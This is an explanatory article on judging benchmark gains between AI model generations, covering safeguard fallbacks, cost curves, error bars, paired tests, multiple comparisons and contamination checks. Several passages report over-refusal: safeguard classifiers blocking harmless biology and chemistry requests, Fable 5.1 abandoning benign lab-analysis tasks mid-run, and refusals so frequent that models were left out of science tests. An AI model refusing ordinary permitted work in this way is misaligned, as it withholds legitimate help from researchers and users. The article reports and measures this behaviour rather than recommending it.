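Safeguards can change a science score even when every setting in the test matches. Anthropic releases each of its most capable models under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable, which is available to everyone, has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which is available only to approved organisations.

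When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that separate AI systems, called classifiers, check each request for signs of misuse. If they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. At launch, Anthropic set the classifiers to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the API refused a flagged question, testers could either retry it on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Vals AI published GPQA Diamond scores for Fable 5 both ways, 93.18% with retries and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8, the older model, correctly answered the questions that make up the 37.6-point difference, which are about two in five of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. Anthropic had said that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but that was an average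 over all users, few of whom ask about graduate-level chemistry.

Retries are especially misleading when the fallback model is also the predecessor in the comparison. On the rerouted questions, the predecessor is then competing with itself, and the expected difference is zero. If r is the share of questions rerouted,

observed gain = (1 − r) × (gain on the questions that the successor answered itself).

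Suppose the predecessor gets 80% of every kind of question right, the successor would get 90%, and safeguards block the successor on 40% of the test. If blocked questions are retried on the predecessor, the successor's reported score is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%, so a real gain of 10 points looks like 6. If refusals count as failures, the successor scores 0.6 × 90% = 54% and appears to be 26 points worse than the predecessor.

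Vals AI ran Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at maximum effort with the same temperature and token limit, and their GPQA Diamond scores were only a quarter of a point apart. But the fallback models differed. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Opus 4.8, while its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Each score combines answers from more than one model, so the small difference between them is weak evidence about whether Fable itself improved at biology or chemistry.

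The safeguards also changed between the two launches. In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same figure for medical and biology questions at the launch of Fable 5.1 in September. A biology score for Fable 5 could therefore have risen between June and September without any change to the model. Some Terminal-Bench-Science tasks are in the life sciences, so looser safeguards might also account for part of the gain on that benchmark, from 21.4% for Fable 5 to 52.6% for Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's launch table. To check this, a reader would need to know how many tasks each model refused.

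Comparing Fable with Mythos isolates the effect of cybersecurity safeguards, because the underlying model is the same. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own table for version 5.1, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of general computer tasks. The safeguards caused the drop, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

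Blocked tasks can be hard to recognise in the results. LatchBio, a company that makes software for analysing biological data, found that Fable 5.1 refused some harmless tasks, and that on most of its benchmarks the refusals usually came after the model had started work. A typical run of this kind had already used about 1,900 tokens and four commands. A tester who checks only whether the final answer is correct would record such a run as an ordinary failure.

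Safeguards can also leave a model without a score. OpenAI omitted Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from its results on three life-science tests because the models refused most of the questions.

Whether a tester should count the fallback answers depends on what the reader wants to know. A biologist choosing a subscription needs the score with safeguards and fallback in place, because that is the service on sale. Someone asking what the new model itself can do should look for a Mythos score, or for a comparison limited to the items that the new model answered. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports such a comparison. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without fallback, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the same tasks. But Fable 5 was blocked mostly on science tasks, so the comparison leaves out much of what a scientist would care about.

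### Three fair comparisons

Even without safeguards, there is more than one fair way to compare two models:

| Comparison | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | What changes if a user replaces the model and nothing else? | The settings may suit one model better |
| Equal cost | Which model gives better results for the same money? | Prices can change when the models don't |
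| Each model at its best known setup | How much can each model do with the best methods found so far? | People may have searched harder for one model's best setup |

Identical settings can still favour one model, although they seem the most scientific choice and ARC Prize uses its standard harness for this reason. A company may have spent months refining a prompt to correct the predecessor's misunderstandings, and the successor may misread the same prompt in other ways that nobody has corrected yet. Identical settings can also favour the successor, if the company built its current harness around that model and then ran the predecessor in it.

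A shared token limit can also make a better model score below its predecessor. Suppose the predecessor never reaches the limit and scores 80%. The successor would score 90% with enough tokens, but it thinks for longer and runs out before answering 15% of the questions. If those questions are no harder than the rest, it scores 0.85 × 90% = 76.5%.

Effort labels such as "high" don't stand for a fixed amount of thinking. Two models run at the same label may use very different numbers of tokens, so using the same label doesn't ensure that they cost the same or take the same time.

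Giving each model its best known setup avoids these handicaps. When OpenAI launched Astra, it did this for effort settings, reporting "the maximum at any effort" for each model. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the high setting, while max gave 98.6%. Taking the highest of several results raises a score slightly, because the best run is often a lucky one, so the comparison is fair only if the predecessor had as many chances. Epoch AI also warns that adapting a harness to each model makes it tempting to keep adjusting the harness until the score on that test rises, which may not help with other work.

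Comparing two models at equal cost can reverse their ranking. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 58 to 55 when both run at max effort, but Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 a task and GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27. At low effort, Opus 5.5 costs about a dollar a task and scores 35. These models come from rival companies, but the same reversal can happen between a new model and its predecessor.

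The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because models use different numbers of tokens. Anthropic charged 20% less per token for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, but the average cost of an index task at max effort was $26.54 for Fable 5.2, compared with $13.04 for Fable 5.1 in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. One of the nine tests in the index changed slightly in between, which may explain a little of the increase. Fable 5.2 leads the index with a score of 65, but it cost about twice as much per task as its predecessor.

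A curve of score against cost contains all of this information, whereas a single score is only one point on it. To draw the curve, a tester runs each model at several effort levels and plots the score against the average cost of an item. An invented example shows how to read the result:

| Cost per item | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 48% |
| $2 | 55% | 60% |
| $4 | 60% | 65% |
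| $8 | not available | 68% |

A launch table would probably list 68% against 60%, a gain of eight points. The curve shows a gain of five points at $2 and $4, and a slight lead for the predecessor at $1. It also shows that the successor reaches the predecessor's best score at half the cost. A laboratory that runs millions of cheap queries might reasonably keep the old model, while one with a few hard problems would switch.

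When one model's curve lies above the other's along its whole length, that model did better on the test whatever the user's budget. For example, Claude Mythos 5 was ahead at every price on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The horizontal axis should show measured cost, since effort labels can also mislead here. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra's most expensive run was the one with no reasoning, which cost almost twice as much as the run at max effort. Testers can also plot tokens or minutes, which don't change when a company changes its prices. OpenAI used time for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

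### When nobody has rerun the older model

People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. If the predecessor's score dates from its own launch, only the successor's score benefits from the year of improvements in prompts, tools and harnesses since then. Part of the gap between the scores then comes from these improvements, which might have helped the old model just as much.

OpenAI's launch table, for example, listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 92.1 points. The Next Web points out that Sol was run with the standard harness and Astra with the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness for both, the gain is still 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points come from running Astra with the adapter.

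The launch table has no score for Sol with the adapter, so it can't show how far apart the two models are when both use it. The adapter might have helped Sol very little or a lot. Harnesses have greatly improved other models' results on this test. For example, Claude Opus 5 originally scored 30.2%, but it cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

Developers sometimes rerun their older models under the same conditions as the new one. When OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, it removed the six-hour time limit for both Astra and the older Sol. It also ran Sol on a new set of software vulnerabilities from the three months before Astra's launch, which were too recent for Sol to have an earlier score on them.

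A rerun can still put the predecessor at a disadvantage. On that new set, OpenAI reported 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, then explained in a footnote that Sol's score was an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's first figure and a little over three times its second. But The Next Web reports that the 11.5% figure comes from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol.

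Some scores are missing. OpenAI's launch table gives a score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools for Astra but not for Sol, so a reader can't work out the gain on one of the two best-known science exams. Taking Sol's score from another tester would bring back the problems of unmatched settings.

### What a launch table must disclose

Some testers already publish much of what a reader needs. Artificial Analysis lists its result for the newest Claude model as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", a label that includes the effort level and how blocked questions were handled. Vals AI lists the temperature, token limit and effort for each model, and for Fable 5.1 it reported several scores with and without answers from a fallback model. On SRE Bench, three quarters of the tasks involved a fallback model, and the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69% when those tasks were counted as failures.

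For each score, of the old model as well as the new one, a launch table or its notes should state:

- the exact model and how the testers reached it (in 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 scores from an internal build that the public couldn't use)
- the version of the test, who ran it and when, and whether the predecessor's score is new or copied
- the reasoning effort, and whether the score is the best of several settings
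- the prompt and temperature, if they differ from a published standard
- the limits on tokens, turns and time, and how many items ran into them
- the tools and the harness
- the number of attempts and the way of combining them
- the grader, including the name of any model that acted as judge
- the share of items that safeguards blocked or rerouted, the model that answered instead, and the score with those items counted as failures
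- the average cost of an item, preferably at more than one effort level

If a company revises a figure later, it should also say what changed, as Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI proposed after the edits to OpenAI's page. When some of these details are missing, readers can use the size of the gap to judge how much that matters. An unstated temperature is unlikely to explain a ten-point gain on a multiple-choice exam, but an unstated harness could explain all of a gain that size on an agent task.

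## Deciding whether the difference exceeds chance

Two equally good models will rarely get the same score, even under identical conditions. A test contains only a few of the questions its makers could have written, and a different set might have suited the other model better (item noise). A model also picks its words partly at random, so it can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next (answer noise).

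Most current methods for dealing with both go back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and advises testers to

- publish a standard error with each score
- adjust it when questions come in related groups
- have the model answer each question several times
- compare two models question by question, not just by their totals
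- calculate how small a difference the test could detect.

In 2025 and 2026, other researchers tried this advice on real and simulated results and amended parts of it.

### What repeated runs can and can't fix

For one run over n items with a share p correct, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 70% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 198) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. This includes both the noise from which questions were chosen and the noise from variation in the model's answers, but doesn't separate the two.

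Two hypothetical models both average 70%. The first always solves the same 70% of all possible questions and always fails the rest, while the second has a 70% chance of solving each question. With one run, both have a standard error of 3.3 points. Running each model sixteen times on the same questions divides the second model's standard error by four, to 0.8 points. The first model's stays at 3.3 because it gets the same score on every run, and its score depends on chance only through which questions were chosen.

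Real models fall in between. With K answers to each item,

SE² = (item variance + answer variance / K) / n

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, so the item variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the squared standard error by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

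Most of the standard error in Epoch AI's result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained after sixteen runs. At the model's score of 55%, the formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points for a single run. If all of that were answer noise, sixteen runs would have cut it to 0.9, but Epoch AI still reported about 3 points. Its charts show one standard error on each side of a score, so a reader has to double the bars to get roughly a 95% interval.

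Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. A model that got one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time may now always get the first right and the second wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, but averaging more runs can no longer reduce it.

Item noise matters only when a claim extends beyond the benchmark's own questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed results for 22 models on tests including GPQA Diamond. They distinguish a model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models can differ significantly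 on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider range. "Better at science" is a claim about the wider range, so item noise counts. But nobody drew GPQA's questions at random from that range, so the standard error covers only questions written and selected in much the same way.

Some published error bars reflect only the spread between runs and leave out item noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, advises treating them as lower bounds on the uncertainty, because they also omit the effects of the prompt's wording and the choice of judge model.

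### How large a gap two separate scores need

When all a reader has is two scores and the number of items, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. For scores near 70%, the gap has to be this big:

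| Items | A test of this size | Gap needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Artificial Analysis' private part of CritPt | 20 points |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond | 9 points |
| 1,000 | HLE-Diamond | 4 points |
| 2,500 | Humanity's Last Exam | 2.5 points |

Halving the gap needed to exceed chance takes four times as many items. Scores near the ceiling vary less, so a gap of only 4.3 points is enough between two scores around 95% on GPQA Diamond, although a model that scores 95% can improve by at most 5 points.

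A real improvement can easily miss these thresholds. If a successor is truly 9 points better on questions like GPQA Diamond's, the measured gap will fall below 9 points about half the time by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 13 points here.

On small tests, the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of a score, is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails near 0% and 100%. A model that solves 40 of 41 problems gets an interval from 93% to 102%, and one that solves all 41 gets a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that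 never goes past 100%. For 40 out of 41, the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 99.6%.

### Comparing the models item by item

Both models usually answer the same questions, and questions that are hard for the predecessor tend to be hard for its successor too. The table above ignores this because it is based on the assumption that the two scores came from different sets of questions. A paired comparison accounts for it by using only the questions on which the two models' results differ.

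Suppose a predecessor gets 180 of 198 items right and its successor gets 186. The successor gained 10 items that the predecessor had missed and lost 4 that the predecessor had got right. Both models were right on 176 items and wrong on 8. The scores are 90.9% and 93.9%, a difference of 3.0 points. Treated as separate scores, they give a standard error of 2.7 points for the difference. With g items gained and l items lost, the paired standard error is

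SE(paired) = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

The paired standard error here is √(14 − 36/198) / 198, or 1.9 points. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used this formula to compare models before and after extra training, and its paired standard errors were 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones.

With only 14 changed items, an exact test is safer than the formula. If the models were equally good, each changed item would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The chance that 14 tosses split 10 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.18, so this result is weak evidence of improvement.

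The same six-point rise in the number of correct answers can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many items changed:

| Items gained | Items lost | Paired standard error | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.2 points | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.4 points | 0.07 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.9 points | 0.18 |
| 18 | 12 | 2.8 points | 0.36 |

If the successor had gained 7 and lost 1, the two methods would disagree. The gain would be 2.1 standard errors, just over the 1.96 threshold, but the exact test would give p = 0.07, just short of significance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a similar case with real models. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart on a test of 10,042 questions, with p = 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one. The exact test is conservative. A result that depends on the choice of test is borderline, and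 a few more runs would help more than arguing about which test is right.

Repeated runs help a paired comparison more than a single score. Much of the item noise cancels out when both models answer the same questions, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that answer noise was usually the larger part of what remained across over 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two separate scores near 50% must differ by 11 points to exceed chance. Pairing the items reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. With several runs, the comparison uses each model's average score on each item instead of counting gains and losses.

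In one example, Miller calculates the smallest true difference that a paired comparison would detect 80% of the time with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. The result is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. However, the calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 where the stated assumptions give 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8, so the benefit of repeated runs is slightly larger than Miller reported.

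Launch tables don't give results for individual questions, but other sources sometimes do. Epoch AI publishes logs of its own GPQA Diamond runs, showing each answer and how the grader scored it. Stanford's AIMS Lab has question-level results for 19 systems on 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, although only 39% of the system-question pairs have a result. A reader could compare two of those systems only on the questions that both answered.

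Wang's rule of thumb for readers without item-level data is that, on many tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one score. In the example above, the predecessor's 90.9% has a standard error of 2.0 points, close to the paired standard error of 1.9. For single runs scoring near 70%, the rule lowers the gap needed to exceed chance from 9 points to about 6.4 on GPQA Diamond, and from 2.5 to about 1.8 on Humanity's Last Exam.

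Software now does these calculations from a table of item results. The free program *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reports the gap, its interval, the p-value and the number of items in one sentence. For the invented case, that sentence would give a gain of 3.0 points, a 95% interval from −0.7 to 6.7, p = 0.18 and 198 items.

### When questions come in groups

All of these formulas assume that the items are independent. If five questions are about the same figure and a model misreads it, the model may get all five wrong, so those questions provide less information than five unrelated ones would. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the true standard error was three times what the usual formula gives.

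With m items in each group and a correlation of ρ between results within a group, SE² grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary on school mathematics problems generated from templates. When each of 100 problems came from its own template, the standard deviation of scores across problem sets was 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, which makes the design effect 7.7, so the 100 problems gave only about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

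Groups matter less when the items in them have little in common. SWE-bench Verified takes its programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the typical correlation within a project is below 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random. A tester with so few groups can't measure this effect from the results alone. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Intervals that used the correlation from earlier models' results contained it about 95% of the time.

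In a paired comparison, the standard error depends on whether the differences between the two models cluster in groups of questions. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, which is nearly 15 standard errors if every question is treated as independent. But most of the gap came from a few subjects, and adjusting for this makes it only about 2.6 standard errors.

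That adjustment is too strict for some claims. Qiu showed on another mathematics test that grouping questions by subject and difficulty adds no uncertainty if every version of the test has the same mix of both. A reader who cares only about the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro can therefore use the ordinary standard error. A reader interested in academic subjects in general should use the adjusted one, because a different choice of subjects could have produced a very different gap between the models.

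### Many rows and many candidates

At the 5% level, about one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will look significant. The launch table for Claude Fable 5.2 had fourteen benchmarks. If a successor and its predecessor were equally good on fourteen independent tests, there would be a 51% chance of at least one significant difference and a 30% chance of at least one in the successor's favour. A headline about the successor's best result may therefore reflect chance alone.

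The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of rows. With fourteen rows, a difference must then reach p < 0.0036, or about 2.9 standard errors. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% × 1/14, the next with 5% × 2/14, and so on up to 5%. The reader finds the last p-value below its limit and accepts that difference and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted differences should be false.

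Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a ranking. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and corrected for all 36 possible pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant. A reader who cared only about GPQA Diamond from the start doesn't need a correction, because they didn't search through the other rows.

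Small gains in many rows can also add up to good evidence, even if no single gain is significant. If the models were equally good, the chance that one of them would lead on at least 12 of 14 independent tests would be about 1.3%. This calculation only works if the company didn't choose the rows after seeing the results.

Companies also choose which version of a model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If ten runs of the same model vary with a standard error of 2 points, the best will score about 3 points above the average by chance.

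*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how much larger a lead must be when a company tests several variants of a model and reports only the best. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. Under the assumptions Yang and Chen tried, the 27 variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts. The best variant would have to lead a rival by roughly 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors to show that it is better, compared with 1.6 for a single model in the same one-sided test.

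On the audited public leaderboard, 391 of 394 claims that one model was better than the next in the ranking lacked statistical support, even without hidden variants. But neighbours in a long ranking are close by definition, and a new model is often much further ahead of its predecessor.

Running the chosen version again on the same test removes the effect of lucky answers on its score, but the company may still have picked a version that happened to suit those questions. A score on a test that the company didn't use to choose the version avoids both problems.

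### Secure gains and useful gains

On a large enough test, even a tiny gain is statistically significant. The seventh and eighth models in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro ranking were 0.91 points apart, or about 4.5 standard errors. The 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.3 points, so the lead is almost certainly real but small.

In the invented GPQA Diamond comparison, the interval runs from −0.7 to 6.7 points. It includes both a slight decline and an improvement that would remove nearly three quarters of the predecessor's errors. The difference is not significant, but this isn't evidence that the models are equal, because 198 questions were too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

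A practical approach is to choose the smallest worthwhile gain before looking at the scores, then compare it with the whole interval. If a laboratory would switch models only for a gain of at least 2 points, the MMLU-Pro lead is too small and the GPQA Diamond result is inconclusive. An interval from 3 to 7 points would justify switching. The right minimum depends on how much someone uses the model. If a 0.91-point gain carried over to their own work, a company classifying a million abstracts a year would classify about 9,000 more correctly, while a student asking twenty questions a week would get one more right answer every five or six weeks.

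## Testing whether the new model had seen the questions

If the new model saw some of the questions or answers during training, its score partly measures recall, and even a gain much larger than chance would produce can come from memory. Error bars don't reveal this, because a model that has memorised an answer tends to give it in every run. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had the answer key beforehand.

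### How questions reach a model

Contamination can happen in several ways, and each calls for a different safeguard:

| Route | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Copied test files | A web crawler collects a benchmark's file from a code-sharing site | Keeping the questions private, or deleting matching documents from the training data |
| Discussions and solutions | A forum thread works through one exam problem | The same, though short quotations are harder to find |
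| Paraphrases and translations | A practice site rewords the question | Keeping the questions private, since text matching often fails |
| Source material | The training data includes the case report behind a medical question | Writing questions that combine several sources |
| Similar items | Thousands of practice problems follow the same pattern as the test | Changing names and numbers, then measuring how far the score falls |
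| Web search during the test | The model finds the question and its answer on a homework site | Cutting off the web, or checking what the model read |

A private test set protects against only the first three routes. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics test built from published case reports. The questions have not leaked, but the reports are on the web, so a model trained on them can recall the link between a gene and a disease without working it out.

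Whether recalling a published result counts as contamination depends on what the score is used to claim. Chemists also learn chemistry by reading papers, so it is fair to say that a model that recalls a published result knows some chemistry. But if the test is meant to show that the model can reason from evidence to a new conclusion, recall makes the score misleading.

### Why the successor is usually more exposed

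The newer model normally has a later training cutoff, so people have had more time to copy and discuss the test before that cutoff. HLE's final set of questions dates from April 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives May 2025 as the end of the model's web data. (A system card is a company's long report on a model's tests and risks.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. The earlier model's training data could therefore include a month or two of material about the final HLE questions, and the later model's could include more than a year of it.

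Larger models also memorise more text word for word, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. Companies now train on text written by other models, which may include answers to test questions. A successor that is better at searching the web is also better at finding a leaked answer during the test.

A short calculation shows the effect on a gain. Let c be the share of questions that a model has seen in a useful form, p its accuracy without that help, and m its accuracy on the questions it has seen. If the seen questions are no harder than the others, contamination raises the score by

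inflation = c(m − p)

Suppose two equally good models would each score 70% on unseen questions and 95% on seen ones. If the predecessor has seen 4% of the test, its score rises by 1 point. If the new model has seen 20%, its score rises by 5. The launch table then shows a gain of 4 points, although the new model is no better. If both models had seen the same 20%, both scores would be 5 points too high, but the table would correctly show no gain.

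### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Programs usually do this by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. If a document shares enough n-grams with the test, the developer deletes that document before training.

Anthropic filtered Opus 4.5's training data in two ways. For multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, it deleted every document that contained five or more exact question-answer pairs. For tests with longer texts, it split the tests and the training documents into runs of 20 tokens and deleted documents with more than 40% overlap. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of the tests and found low levels of contamination for many of them, including HLE.

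These filters miss some test questions. A web page that discusses one or two GPQA questions falls below the limit of five pairs. Unusual formatting or paraphrasing can also hide a match. In a 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, training a fairly small model on reworded test questions raised its scores to the level of GPT-4, and n-gram filters didn't catch the reworded questions.

An answer from Opus 4.5 led Anthropic to check the model's training data for test questions. The question came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and asked for a probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and then for m + n. The model's working ended with 27,903/32,768, which gives a sum of 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the official answer. Nothing in its working led to 237. Anthropic found that the training data still contained reworded AIME questions, official solutions and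 model-written answers.

Outsiders can seldom run this kind of search, because companies rarely publish their training data. The results also depend on the length of the n-gram, so figures from two studies may not be comparable, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes. OLMo 2's training data is public, and Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched it for a 15-word passage from the middle of each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The search found the passage for 53% of the problems long enough to test, mostly in data collected for mathematics. With a 25-word passage, the figure was 35%.

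In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the public web for 513 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. For 13.8% of the questions, they found both substantial matching text and the correct answer. This shows how easily a crawler could have collected the questions, but not whether any model learned them.

To make the search easier, a test's makers put a long, meaningless string of characters, called a canary, in every file, and developers delete any document that contains it. Anthropic did this filtering for Opus 4.5. The method works well for whole copied files but misses questions copied without the string. It also works only if developers are willing to filter. Anthropic suggested adding canaries to published model answers too, because some had ended up in its own data.

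### Asking the model to complete the question

A tester who doesn't have the training data can look for signs that the model has memorized the questions. In a completion test, the model receives the first part of a question, and if it reproduces the rest word for word, it has probably seen the question before. In an earlier study that Anand discusses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of the problems exactly.

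Anand then used seven open-weight models to measure how often such tests go wrong. To count false alarms, Anand included problems from AIME 2026, which took place after all seven were released. When the models received 80% of the text, they still completed 6.2% of these problems exactly, but with 40% or 60% they completed none. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem.

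Looser scoring creates more false alarms. When close matches counted, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared to remember 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left to complete, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. To filter out false alarms, Anand gives the same fragments to models from other families. If they can complete a problem too, its ending is probably predictable. Excluding such problems reduced the share of the set that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared to remember from 22.6% to 11.4%, and the Olmo model's share from 8.0% to 1.6%.

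Completion tests can also miss real contamination, so a new model that completes fewer problems than its predecessor hasn't necessarily seen fewer of them. DeepSeek made one of the seven models by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on reasoning examples. The original model completed over half of the problems exactly, while the new version completed only 2.6%. The extra training may have made the model less likely to recite the problems without removing the benefit of having seen them, although Anand's experiment can't prove this.

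For multiple-choice exams, a tester can hide one of the wrong options, tell the model which option is right, and ask for the missing text. Knowledge of the subject helps little, because the question writer could have chosen many other wrong answers. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on six older models, which reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases on average. Their headline figure of 72.5% also counts partial matches and cases in which a model supplied one missing word in a question. Good language models can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so the 72.5% is weak evidence of memorization without a comparison on questions the models could not have seen.

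Other methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. A model that has trained on a test file may find the questions more probable in their published order than in a shuffled one. *Excess Separability* calls this comparison the most statistically careful of the methods that need no access to the training data. It detects training on a copy of the file, but not on a forum thread about one question. Methods that score individual passages give weak signals for modern models, according to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), and small changes in wording can change the result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that two of the best-known passage-scoring methods work on exact copies but are less reliable on paraphrases.

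### Rewriting the questions

A tester can estimate how much a model's score depends on the published questions by rewriting them. The tester changes each question so that its answer changes but its difficulty stays about the same, then runs the model on both versions.

Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and did not release to the public. It used CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic had filtered the images out of the training data but found that most of the question-answer pairs were in it. It then rewrote 100 items by hand, for example changing a question about the second-highest line in a chart to ask about the second-lowest. Anthropic's system card shows the results in a chart, and *Section 6*, an online summary of the card, gives the scores as 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1%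 on the rewritten ones. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better on the rewritten set. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed much to the score.

That conclusion is reasonable for large effects. On 100 questions, a single run at 83% has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the test could have missed an inflation of several points. Anthropic also gave no score on the rewritten questions for the predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, so the experiment is evidence about the new model's score but not about its gain over the predecessor.

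A small average difference can also hide larger effects that cancel out. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for methods that try to remove the effect of memorised questions, and the same can happen with rewritten tests. Suppose memory raises a model's chance of success by 40 percentage points on 10 of 100 questions, which adds 4 points to the original score. If the rewriting also makes the other questions slightly easier and adds 4 points to the rewritten score, the two averages will be equal. Testers can find such cases by running both versions of each question many times and comparing the results question by question.

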